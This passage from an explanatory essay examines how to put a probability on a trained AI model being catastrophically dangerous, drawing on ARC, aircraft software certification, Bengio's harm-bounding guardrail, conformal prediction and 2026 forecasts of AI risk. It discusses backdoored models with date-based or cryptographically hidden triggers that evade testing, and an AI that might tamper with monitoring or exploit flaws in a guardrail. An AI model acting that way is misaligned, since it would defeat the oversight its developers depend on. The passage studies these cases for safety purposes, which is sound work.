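The credence that a bad input exists is 1/2. This credence matters more if an adversary might already know such an input. Testing lowers it very slowly. If a tester tried half of all the inputs and saw only zeros, it would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. With 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a million clean tests would barely change it.

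This example creates a problem for some of ARC's methods, which describe a network's internal activations with a probability distribution. If that distribution includes only activations that real inputs can produce, the estimate is the exact failure rate over some distribution of inputs, so it can be above zero only if a bad input exists. Nobody can feasibly tell whether one does, so such a method will generally return zero instead of 1/(2*N*). ARC concludes that a good estimator must give weight to possibilities it cannot rule out, even if they are in fact contradictory, such as a bad input that the function doesn't have.

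A best guess of this kind can also be badly wrong in a way that the number does not reflect. Christiano and colleagues rely on what they call the presumption of independence, which treats two events as independent until we learn that they are related. A random number below *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*, so the presumption suggests about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of primes below *N* that differ by 2. This reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs, and most mathematicians expect that there are. But it also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is false because one number in each such pair is even and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities cover only the chance of coincidence, not the chance that somebody will notice a connection that overturns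 the argument.

For very small risks, this omission can matter more than the estimate. In the earlier example, multiplying the probabilities of three conditions gave a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that a detector would raise the alarm. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the three conditions share a cause and always occur together. If they do, the true chance of an alarm is one in a million. The assessor's overall probability is then at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, or 10 billion times the original estimate.

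### A program that may never fail

Engineers who certify aircraft software also assign probabilities to facts that are already settled. Rushby (2009) explains why in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected over the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If there are 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each must have a probability of about one in a billion per hour. Rushby cites a calculation that testing software to this level could take 114,000 years.

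Certification relies instead on checks of the requirements, the code and the links between them, and these checks do not measure a failure rate. Rushby credits Littlewood with the idea that they support the claim that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it, though it may have minor bugs. More checks make assessors more confident that the program is perfect, and they can express this confidence as a probability.

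Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this probability to predict how a program will do over a long period. Let *P* be the probability that it is perfect, and *p* the probability that it fails on a random demand if it is faulty. A demand is one occasion of use, such as a flight. If demands are independent, the probability that the program survives *n* of them is

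*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The first term covers the case where the program is perfect and will survive any number of demands. The second covers the case where it is faulty but has been lucky so far. With *P* = 0.9, *p* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 100,000, the formula gives

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.90.

If the program were certainly faulty, its chance of surviving would be only 0.0045 per cent. The table compares three states of knowledge about a program:

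| Demands | 90% likely to be perfect, otherwise fails 1 time in 10,000 | Certain to be faulty, fails 1 time in 10,000 | Certain to be faulty, fails 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 0.0045% | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0% | almost 0 | 0.0045% |

The programs in the first and last columns have the same chance of failing on their first demand, one in 100,000. Their chances of failing over a million demands differ greatly, because the doubt about the first program concerns a single fact that applies to every demand, whether it is faulty. Multiplying the first program's average risk by the number of demands would make a long deployment look far more dangerous than it is, and would hide the 10 per cent chance that the program is faulty and almost certain to fail eventually.

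Certifiers usually cannot give a value for *p*, so Rushby and colleagues assume the worst value given the number of clean demands so far. That rate is low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden but high enough to cause failures later. After 1,000 clean flights, the worst value for predicting the next 1,000 is about one failure in 1,400 flights. If *P* was 0.9 at the start, the chance of completing those next 1,000 flights without a failure is at least 97 per cent. The chance is at least 93 per cent for the next 10,000 flights and at least 90 per cent for any longer period.

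Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 failure-free flights, while the aircraft in service may eventually make hundreds of millions. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole period at once. The failure-free flights from those months then support a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

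Two of the formula's assumptions are hard to meet for a large AI model. The first is that *P* is high. Rushby expects assessors to claim perfection for relatively small and simple programs, such as monitors for more complex systems. A large language model is far more complex than such a monitor, and nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads code. If "perfect" means that no prompt at all could cause a catastrophe, *P* may be close to zero. It could be higher for a narrower claim, for example that the model will never deliberately cause a catastrophe.

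The formula also assumes that future demands resemble past ones. The model that waits until 2032 to fail would have a perfect record until then, and each year without a failure would raise the calculated probability that the next year will also pass without one.

### Which other models are like this one?

To estimate *P*, Rushby and colleagues suggest either asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that have passed the same checks and say how many would ever fail, or counting how many such systems have never failed in service. Both methods require a reference class, a set of cases that includes the one being assessed. Most cases belong to many such sets, and the estimate can vary greatly depending on which set the assessor chooses.

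Suppose someone downloads one of the detectors of made-up answers that Choi and colleagues trained, and wants to know how likely it is to be one of the failures. The detector is a RoBERTa-large model trained on question answering. Across the three tasks reported earlier, 67 of 117 RoBERTa-large runs failed (57 per cent). Across four models, 70 of 236 question-answering runs failed (30 per cent). Among RoBERTa-large runs on question answering, 13 of 59 failed (22 per cent), which is lower than both of the other rates.

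The narrowest class seems best here, but it exists only because someone carried out 59 runs. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a life insurer that wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. Nobody else is exactly like Alice, so the insurer has to count people who differ from her and decide which differences matter. A model that a developer has trained only once raises the same problem. It can be grouped with models of its size, models from its developer or models that passed the same safety tests, but it is the only model with all of its features.

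Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes less serious when there are many predictions. If two forecasting methods often disagree, the cases on which they disagree form their own reference class, and the outcomes in that class will show that at least one method is wrong. This requires many cases with observable outcomes, and it does not settle the probability for any one of them.

Treating the probability as a credence doesn't remove the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes this point about medicine, where a doctor who assigns a probability to an individual patient still has to work out which objective facts should determine the credence. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of every leading interpretation of probability face some form of the problem, and that the versions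 that avoid it give up too much. For example, if a credence may take any value that obeys the rules of probability, it is unclear why anyone else should let it guide their decisions. A developer can obey those rules and have a credence of one in a billion that its model is dangerous, but regulators need a reason to share that credence.

ARC warns against using random networks as the reference class for a trained network. Even if someone could calculate the probability that a random network behaves catastrophically, it would be "a terrible estimate" for the trained one. ARC's example is a model that causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of conditions, each of which a random input meets seven times in eight. For a random formula with 100 conditions, the average share of inputs that satisfy it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.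 That is a sensible estimate for a randomly chosen formula, but it could be far too low if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it.

ARC's proposed remedy, mentioned earlier, is to follow the network through training and update the estimate at each step. ARC argues that this should be computationally feasible in principle, because training itself takes limited compute and includes all the information needed to select the final weights.

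The finished weights alone might not be enough. In the scrambling attack described under the second view, only someone who has the key used to build the trigger can feasibly detect it in the finished function. So two people with identical weights could again reasonably have different credences. The remedy is mostly a hope for now. The ARC researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using what training adds to a network to improve an estimate.

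### Relying on the most cautious plausible theory

If assessors cannot agree on one probability, they can consider several explanations of the evidence and act on the most worrying one that remains plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a bound on the probability of harm. Its guardrail checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the bound is too high.

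They illustrate it with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outweigh the one member who correctly predicts harm. If it uses the highest prediction of harm instead, its estimate will be at least as high as the true theory's.

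Each theory τ has a prior probability, which expresses how plausible it is before any data. Given the data *D*, its posterior probability *P*(τ | *D*) is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of *D* under τ. Each theory also predicts a probability of harm *h*(τ) for a proposed action. Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds on *h*(τ\*), where τ\* is the true theory.

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent and come from a distribution that never changes. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ for which *P*(τ | *D*) × *h*(τ) is largest. With enough data, *h*(τ′) is at least as high as *h*(τ\*). The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory almost surely becomes the most probable one, so *P*(τ′ | *D*) ≤ *P*(τ\* | *D*). But τ′ has the largest product, so

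*P*(τ′ | *D*) × *h*(τ′) ≥ *P*(τ\* | *D*) × *h*(τ\*).

The first factor on the left is no larger than the first factor on the right, so the second factor on the left must be at least as large as the second factor on the right. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

The other bound allows the observations to depend on one another and their distribution to change, as happens when an AI's actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

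*h*(τ\*) ≤ the highest *h*(τ) among the theories it keeps,

for every action and at every time.

If the true theory generates the data, 1/*P*(τ\* | *D*) does not rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it were a share price and the chance were higher, a trader could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the guardrail in that case always keeps the true theory.

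This bound combines several probabilities that are often confused, and none of them ranges over training runs. The prior is a credence, 1 − δ ranges over the observations that the true theory might generate, and *h*(τ\*) is the chance of harm from one action under the true theory.

The bound is most useful when an average over theories would hide a danger. Suppose theories with a combined posterior of 98 per cent predict no harm from an action, and one theory with a posterior of 2 per cent predicts a 50 per cent chance of harm. The average is 1 per cent, but if α is low enough to include the 2 per cent theory, the guardrail uses 50 per cent. With a prior of one in 1,000 for the true theory and δ at 1 per cent, α must be below one in 100,000, so the guardrail has to include some very improbable theories.

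Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Each action earned a random reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so the bound gave a guarantee only when α was below about one in 1,000. The guardrail prevented most explosions when α was close to zero, but it also blocked almost every action. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions if it accepted a 10 per cent risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

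The cautious approach has an advantage when more data cannot distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records harm. As long as the monitoring works, both predict the same observations. A guardrail with a small enough α is likely to keep both theories. If tampering with the monitoring counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

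All of this requires computing the posterior. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true posterior without unlimited data. But the estimates would come from a trained neural network, which might contain errors that the AI proposing the actions could learn to exploit. Theorem 5.26, from the previous section, concerns how often training would produce a dangerous network of this kind.

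The bounds also require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. In a game with 1,024 theories, experimenters can ensure this. For a model in the real world, nobody can write down the full list, and a broad prior might give the true theory a probability of only one in a trillion. α would then have to be even smaller, and the guardrail might keep some theory that predicts harm from almost any action. If the list omits the true theory, the bounds guarantee nothing about the actual risk. For example, if every theory on the list predicts that the model will behave in 2032 as it does today, the guardrail could accept every action the model proposes, including the catastrophic one.

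## Does the training randomness still matter once the model exists?

Suppose a developer has just trained one model with recipe A, which in one training run out of 100 produces a model certain to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has tested the model yet. One engineer argues that the 1 per cent no longer matters, because training is over, the other models the recipe might have produced don't exist, and this one is either dangerous or harmless. A colleague accepts all of that but would still act on 1 per cent, because nothing anyone knows distinguishes this run from any other.

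The engineer is talking about the model's own failure rate, while the colleague is talking about how confident anyone should be that this rate is 0. Both can be right on the day training ends. They disagree about what the developer should report, and about how much the developer must learn about the model before disregarding the training recipe's failure rate.

### Two instruments and a coin

Statisticians have argued about a similar question since the 1950s. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, Cox (1958) imagined an experimenter who takes a single measurement *x* to test whether a quantity is zero or positive. A random device, such as a coin toss, determines whether the measurement comes from an imprecise source with a large spread σ₁ or a precise one with a much smaller spread σ₂. The experimenter knows which source was used and wants to declare a zero quantity positive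 at most 5 per cent of the time.

Two rules meet that target:

| | False alarms, imprecise source | False alarms, precise source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare "positive" above 1.64σ₁ or 1.64σ₂ | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Declare "positive" above 1.28σ₁ or 5σ₂ | 10% | almost 0 | 5% |

The second rule is better on average. If the true value equals σ₁, it detects this about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the first rule. Cox accepts it for someone who only wants a rule with certain long-run properties, but calls it "surely no good" for learning from the data in hand. An experimenter with a reading from the imprecise source would report a 5 per cent error rate when the rate for such readings is 10 per cent, and would justify this by citing the precise source, which the experimenter did not use.

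*67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (Error Statistics, 2025), an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, retells the example as a joke. A woman tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. She knows she got the bad scale but still says her method is right 75 per cent of the time. The remedy is the weak conditionality principle, under which an experimenter who knows which instrument produced the data should base her conclusions on how that instrument behaves.

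This seems to support the engineer. The models that training could have produced but didn't are like the scale left on the shelf. A developer who knew that its model was the dangerous one could hardly justify reporting a 1 per cent risk.

### The same scale without its label

However, the principle applies only when the experimenter knows which instrument she has. A developer has all of the model's weights but still can't tell which kind of model it is. Cox's argument also assumes that the choice of instrument reveals nothing about the quantity being measured, whereas the developer is trying to find out which kind of model the recipe produced.

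Cox discusses that situation earlier in the same paper. He writes that people generally agree on using Bayes's theorem when a random procedure with known probabilities has selected the thing under study. The recipe's failure rate is then the starting point, as the colleague says, and evidence about the model changes it.

The two positions are compatible, as we can see by removing the label from the scale. If the woman doesn't know which scale she has, her credence that the next reading will be correct should be 75 per cent. If she then weighs an object whose weight she already knows and the reading is correct, the probability that she has the good scale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her credence that the next reading will be correct rises to 83 per cent. After five correct readings, that credence is 98.5 per cent. One wrong reading proves that she has the bad scale, and her credence drops to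 50 per cent.

The developer's credence that one model will fail therefore equals the recipe's failure rate, as long as the developer knows that rate and has learned nothing that is more likely for a model that fails than for one that doesn't, or the reverse. Knowing the model's size, training data and cost doesn't make the two differ, because these are the same for every run of the recipe.

A short test of a trained model can often make the failure rate of its training recipe almost irrelevant. One recipe that Choi and colleagues tested produced 12 failures among 59 detectors of made-up answers, so a customer who receives an untested detector from it should put the chance that it is a failure at about 20 per cent. Suppose the detector then classifies 20 answers correctly, ten of them made up. The chance of this result is 54 per cent for a working detector, which is right about 97 per cent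 of the time, and below 0.1 per cent for a failed one, which is right less than 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the customer has a failure therefore drops below 0.04 per cent.

Some other facts about a finished model leave the recipe's figure unchanged. The bound that Bengio and colleagues prove on dangerous predictors holds within every loss band, so learning the finished predictor's loss doesn't weaken it. But if that bound were one in a million, an alarm from the auditor in the fourth view's example would raise the bound on the credence to about 18 in a million.

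### Ten deployments

Under recipe B, every deployment of every model carries an independent 1 per cent risk. A single deployment is therefore equally risky under both recipes, but ten deployments are not:

| | One model, deployed ten times | Ten separately trained models, deployed once each |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 1% | 9.6% |
| Recipe B | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The entries give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Under recipe A, all ten deployments of a single model have the same outcome, so the risk stays at 1 per cent. If a separate model is trained for each deployment, the chance that at least one model is dangerous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Under recipe B, the risk is about 9.6 per cent in both cases, because it arises independently in each deployment.

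More generally, if deployments of one model are independent given its weights, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* deployments is

1 − E[(1 − *p*(*W*))^*n*] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*p*(*W*)])^*n*.

The right-hand side is the chance for *n* separately trained models. The two sides are equal when every run yields the same failure rate, as under recipe B, and the gap widens as the rates differ more. So to work out the risk of a long deployment, a developer needs to know how much the failure rate varies between training runs as well as its average.

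Tests of the finished model affect the two recipes differently as well. Suppose a dangerous model from recipe A fails each test with probability *s*, independently, and harmless models never fail. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the model is dangerous is

0.01(1 − *s*)^*n* / [0.01(1 − *s*)^*n* + 0.99].

The table gives the resulting chance of a catastrophe in the next deployment.

| Clean tests | Recipe A, *s* = 1 | Recipe A, *s* = 0.1 | Recipe A, *s* = 0 | Recipe B |
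|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.005% | 1% | 1% |

If a test is sure to trigger the fault in any model that has it, passing that test once shows that the model doesn't have the fault. If the tests can't trigger the fault, as with the model that waits for 2032, passing a billion of them shouldn't change what the developer believed when training ended. Under recipe B, the developer already knows that the failure rate is 1 per cent, so passing every test is just good luck.

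Training a new model whenever one fails its tests doesn't remove faults the tests miss. Suppose 1 per cent of runs yield a model with a fault the tests always reveal, and another 1 per cent yield a model with a fault they never reveal. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that this model has the hidden fault is 1 in 99, up from 1 in 100 before testing.

Tests can also help a developer who doesn't know which recipe it has. Suppose it considers A and B equally likely, and its tests resemble deployment so closely that a dangerous model from A fails every one. One clean test is no evidence for either recipe, since a model from either has a 99 per cent chance of passing. But the chance that one model passes 100 tests is still 99 per cent under A, and only 37 per cent under B. If the model passes all 100, the developer's credence in A rises to 73 per cent, and the chance of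 a catastrophe in the next deployment falls to 0.27 per cent.

### Copies that fail together

Developers rarely run just one copy of a model. Ten copies running at once are like ten deployments of one model, so under recipe A they are either all dangerous or all harmless. If one catastrophe doesn't prevent the next, the average number of catastrophes is 0.1 whether the developer deploys ten copies or ten separately trained models, but with copies that average comes from a 1 per cent chance of ten catastrophes.

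Copies of one model are therefore useless as a check on one another. Suppose a power company lets three models vote on each action, so that a catastrophe requires at least two of them to fail. If only the seed determined which models were dangerous, three models trained separately from recipe A would have a 0.03 per cent chance of two or more failing, while three copies of one model would still have a 1 per cent chance. The true figure for separately trained models would be higher, because real models trained from one recipe also tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

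Copies of a model from recipe B would do as well as the three separate models, but only because recipe B assumes independent deployments. That assumption can be wrong for a brittle model, which fails every time on its one bad prompt. If that prompt appears in a news story that every copy reads, all the copies fail on the same day. A leaky model, which has the same small chance of failing on every prompt, is safer in this respect because each copy makes its own random draws.

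A developer can limit the damage by deploying a single copy first. If a dangerous model from recipe A would cause a catastrophe in its first deployment, a developer planning to run 1,000 copies then faces a 1 per cent chance of one catastrophe instead of a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. This helps little if the first catastrophe would be irreversible. It also doesn't help with a fault triggered by a date, such as one in 2032, because every copy would reach that date at the same time.

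### Guarantees for the model in hand

Statisticians have proved theorems about the engineer's complaint. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for attaching error margins to predictions. A model that predicts house prices might give a range for each house, with a guarantee that the range contains the true price at least 90 per cent of the time. The standard guarantee averages over both houses and training sets. Bian and Barber (2022) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that it would still hold if 10 per cent of training sets gave ranges that never contained the price and the other 90 per cent gave ranges that always did. Recipe A has the same pattern, with 1 per cent in place of 10.

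They contrast this with training-conditional coverage, which concerns the miss rate of the model that a particular training set produced. One method, split conformal prediction, achieves it by holding back *n* examples from training and setting the margin from the finished model's errors on them. If the target miss rate is α, then with probability at least 1 − δ the finished model's miss rate is at most

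α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)).

With 1,000 held-back examples, a 10 per cent target and δ at 5 per cent, the bound is 13.9 per cent. The proof treats the finished model as fixed, so the only randomness left is in which examples the developer held back. The result therefore holds for any model that training produces, whatever the seed.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of the finished model's coverage when no two errors can tie. If the margin equals the largest of *n* held-back errors, that distribution implies that the miss rate exceeds *m* with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The same formula applies to *n* tests of one model without a failure, so a bound of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence again takes about 3 million examples.

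Full conformal prediction holds back no data, using every example both to train the model and to set the margin. Bian and Barber prove that it can't offer a similar guarantee without further assumptions. With a million training examples and a 90 per cent target, they construct a contrived learning algorithm for which at least 7.7 per cent of training sets give ranges that practically always miss. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) recovers the guarantee for algorithms whose predictions barely change when the training data change slightly.

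PAC-Bayes bounds, which come from another branch of learning theory, can certify a model using examples that also helped to train it. The classical versions bound the average error of a system that draws a new network from a distribution for every prediction. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes that practitioners often need a guarantee for one fixed model. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) proves such a guarantee for a network that the developer draws once and keeps.

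In their set-up, training starts from weights *v*, learned from separate data, and uses *m* further examples to move them to *w*. The finished network is a single draw from a bell curve with variance σ² around *w*. If there is only one candidate for *v* and the finished network makes no errors on the *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is at most about

(1/*m*) × [‖*w* − *v*‖²/σ² + ln(16√*m*/δ³)].

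The bound weakens as training moves the weights further. Even if training doesn't move them at all, a bound of one in a million with δ at 5 per cent requires about 20 million examples, compared with 3 million failure-free tests on fresh data.

This bound describes a single network, but its δ still covers the training randomness. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains that the probability in such a bound ranges over the training sample and the draw of the model together. Once the developer has drawn the network, the bound is either true or false of it. A δ of five per cent is then at most a reasonable credence that the bound is false, and only while nobody has evidence that this draw was unlucky.

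These results support the engineer wherever fresh examples can reveal the failure, since nobody needs to know how other training runs would have turned out. But they all assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. They give no protection against a fault that appears only on other inputs, and for such a fault the colleague's 1 per cent still applies.

### Which number for which decision

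A developer choosing a recipe needs its failure rate, as the third view holds, and can also use that rate to budget for training runs. Choi and colleagues calculate that a recipe with failure rate β needs 1/(1 − β) runs on average to produce a model that passes. With the recipe that failed in 12 of 59 runs, the developer would need a second run about one time in five and a third about one time in 25. A regulator approving a plan for repeated retraining has a similar need for the rate. According to Error Statistics, the statistician Erich Lehmann allowed that average behaviour may be what matters in some acceptance sampling, where a buyer decides whether to accept batches of goods, but not in scientific inference.

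The decision to release a model should depend on the developer's credence that this particular model is dangerous, given everything the developer has learned about it. A developer that quotes the training recipe's overall failure rate after a worrying audit ignores the audit's evidence about this model. If it reports only that the model passed its tests, it leaves out faults that those tests could not have triggered.

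Even that credence is not enough when the developer deploys many copies. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next deployment could mean a 1 per cent chance that every copy will cause a catastrophe, or an independent 1 per cent risk from each copy. With 1,000 copies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first case and 99.996 per cent in the second. The developer therefore has to say how likely each possible value of *p*(*w*) is.

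A developer would need strong evidence about the trained model to disregard how it was trained. By Bayes's theorem, evidence lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor equal to how many times as likely that evidence is from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Getting from 1 per cent to one in a million takes a factor of about 10,000. The fourth view's auditor passes 95 per cent of harmless models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones, so a pass provides a factor of only 9.5. Five passes would be enough if the audits' mistakes were independent, but if one audit misses a fault, the other four may well miss it too.

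The training recipe still matters even after evidence that strong. Suppose two assessors agree about the audits, but one thinks the recipe yields a dangerous model in 1 per cent of runs and the other thinks 10 per cent. If the audit evidence is 10,000 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, their probabilities that this model is dangerous fall to about one in a million and 11 in a million. The second assessor's odds are still 11 times the first's, as they were before the audits. They can agree that the risk is zero only if they have evidence that a dangerous model could never produce, such as passing a test that is certain to trigger the fault, or a proof that these weights have no catastrophic input.

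## Can a probability be checked when the event cannot repeat?

If one assessor thinks a recipe yields a dangerous model in 1 per cent of training runs and another thinks 10 per cent, a hundred more runs will usually show which estimate is better. If those runs are too expensive, each assessor has only a credence about the one model that exists. If the developer deploys that model and nothing happens, the outcome favours the first assessor's estimate by a factor of only 1.1, because the first gave it a probability of 99 per cent and the second gave it 90 per cent. A catastrophe would favour the second estimate by a factor of ten, but it might kill everyone who could use that evidence.

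This leads to a serious objection to the fourth view. People trust a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chance of rain because it has rained on about one in ten of the days that got that forecast. A credence in a catastrophe that can happen only once can never have such a record. Stating it as a percentage may only make "I am worried" sound more expert, and two experts whose credences differ by a factor of a thousand cannot find out which of them is wrong.

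### The dispute of September 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade (BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. His figure covers everything that AI developers might build in ten years, so it is not a bound for any one model, but the objection that the event cannot repeat applies to both his figure and such a bound.

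Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replied that a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists here. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and study populations. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people, but without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports such a warning from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the backdoor game described earlier, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Some people who do give numbers partly agree with Gold. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has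 put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent but also calls such estimates a "wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. A forecaster can also calculate from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls as size increases, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. The remaining option is the forecaster's own judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ran from 0.25 to 12 per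 cent, and the median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, because a government owes those people reasons they could accept. They don't object to companies using the forecasts privately. By this standard, a developer may act on its own credence that a model is dangerous, but a regulator needs more than its own credence to justify banning the model.

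A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Any decision also implies some view of the probabilities, even if nobody writes down a number. If delaying a model would do a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. An official who weighs only these harms and refuses the delay is acting as though it would lower the chance by less.

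### Keeping score on other questions

Forecasters answer the charge that nobody can check them by pointing to questions that do get answers. A common way to score these is the Brier rule. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *f*, the penalty is (1 − *f*)² if it happens and *f*² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose real credence is *p* therefore expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

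which is smallest when *f* = *p*, so honesty is the best policy. This fails for extinction itself. Nobody would be alive to collect a penalty if it happened, so the best forecast for scoring purposes is always zero.

Other questions can still test whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events they consider 10 per cent likely happen. If a forecaster gave each of 100 independent events a 10 per cent chance and none happened, either the forecaster was badly calibrated or the result was very unlikely, because the chance of it under those forecasts is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that answers such questions about smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, and whether a major government will restrict the release of a model.

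Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill on such questions carries over. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, hardly anyone would believe it. They also argue that a habit of exaggerating rare risks cannot be detected from a forecaster's record. They imagine forecaster F, who always gives the true probability, and forecaster G, who gives 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower and otherwise matches F. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that F is better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier scoring rule. It would take about a hundred million under a logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes more.

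These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, which makes the small difference between them hard to distinguish from luck. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1 per cent. Even fewer are needed to show that a forecast of 1 per cent is too high when the truth is one in a million. If that forecast were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of 300 independent events happened. Confirming a forecast of one in a million takes about 3 million events, by the 3/*n* rule, so a record can expose exaggerated fears much more easily than it can support very small bounds.

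The harder problem is finding 300 events that resemble a catastrophe caused by future AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but only from current AI.

For one trained model, part of the credence is easier to check. A developer could test an auditor like the one in the earlier example by deliberately training faulty models and counting how many the auditor catches. The developer still wouldn't know how common dangerous models are or whether real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

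### Four figures for different events

Published estimates often refer to different events, so they can look more contradictory than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The median forecasts from four language models, collected on September 10, 2026, were 0.47 and 6 per cent for the same years. Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual.

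| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Language models, Forecasting Research Institute | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |
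| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | One kind of AI risk causes, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | More than 10% by 2030, for 18 of 24 risks |

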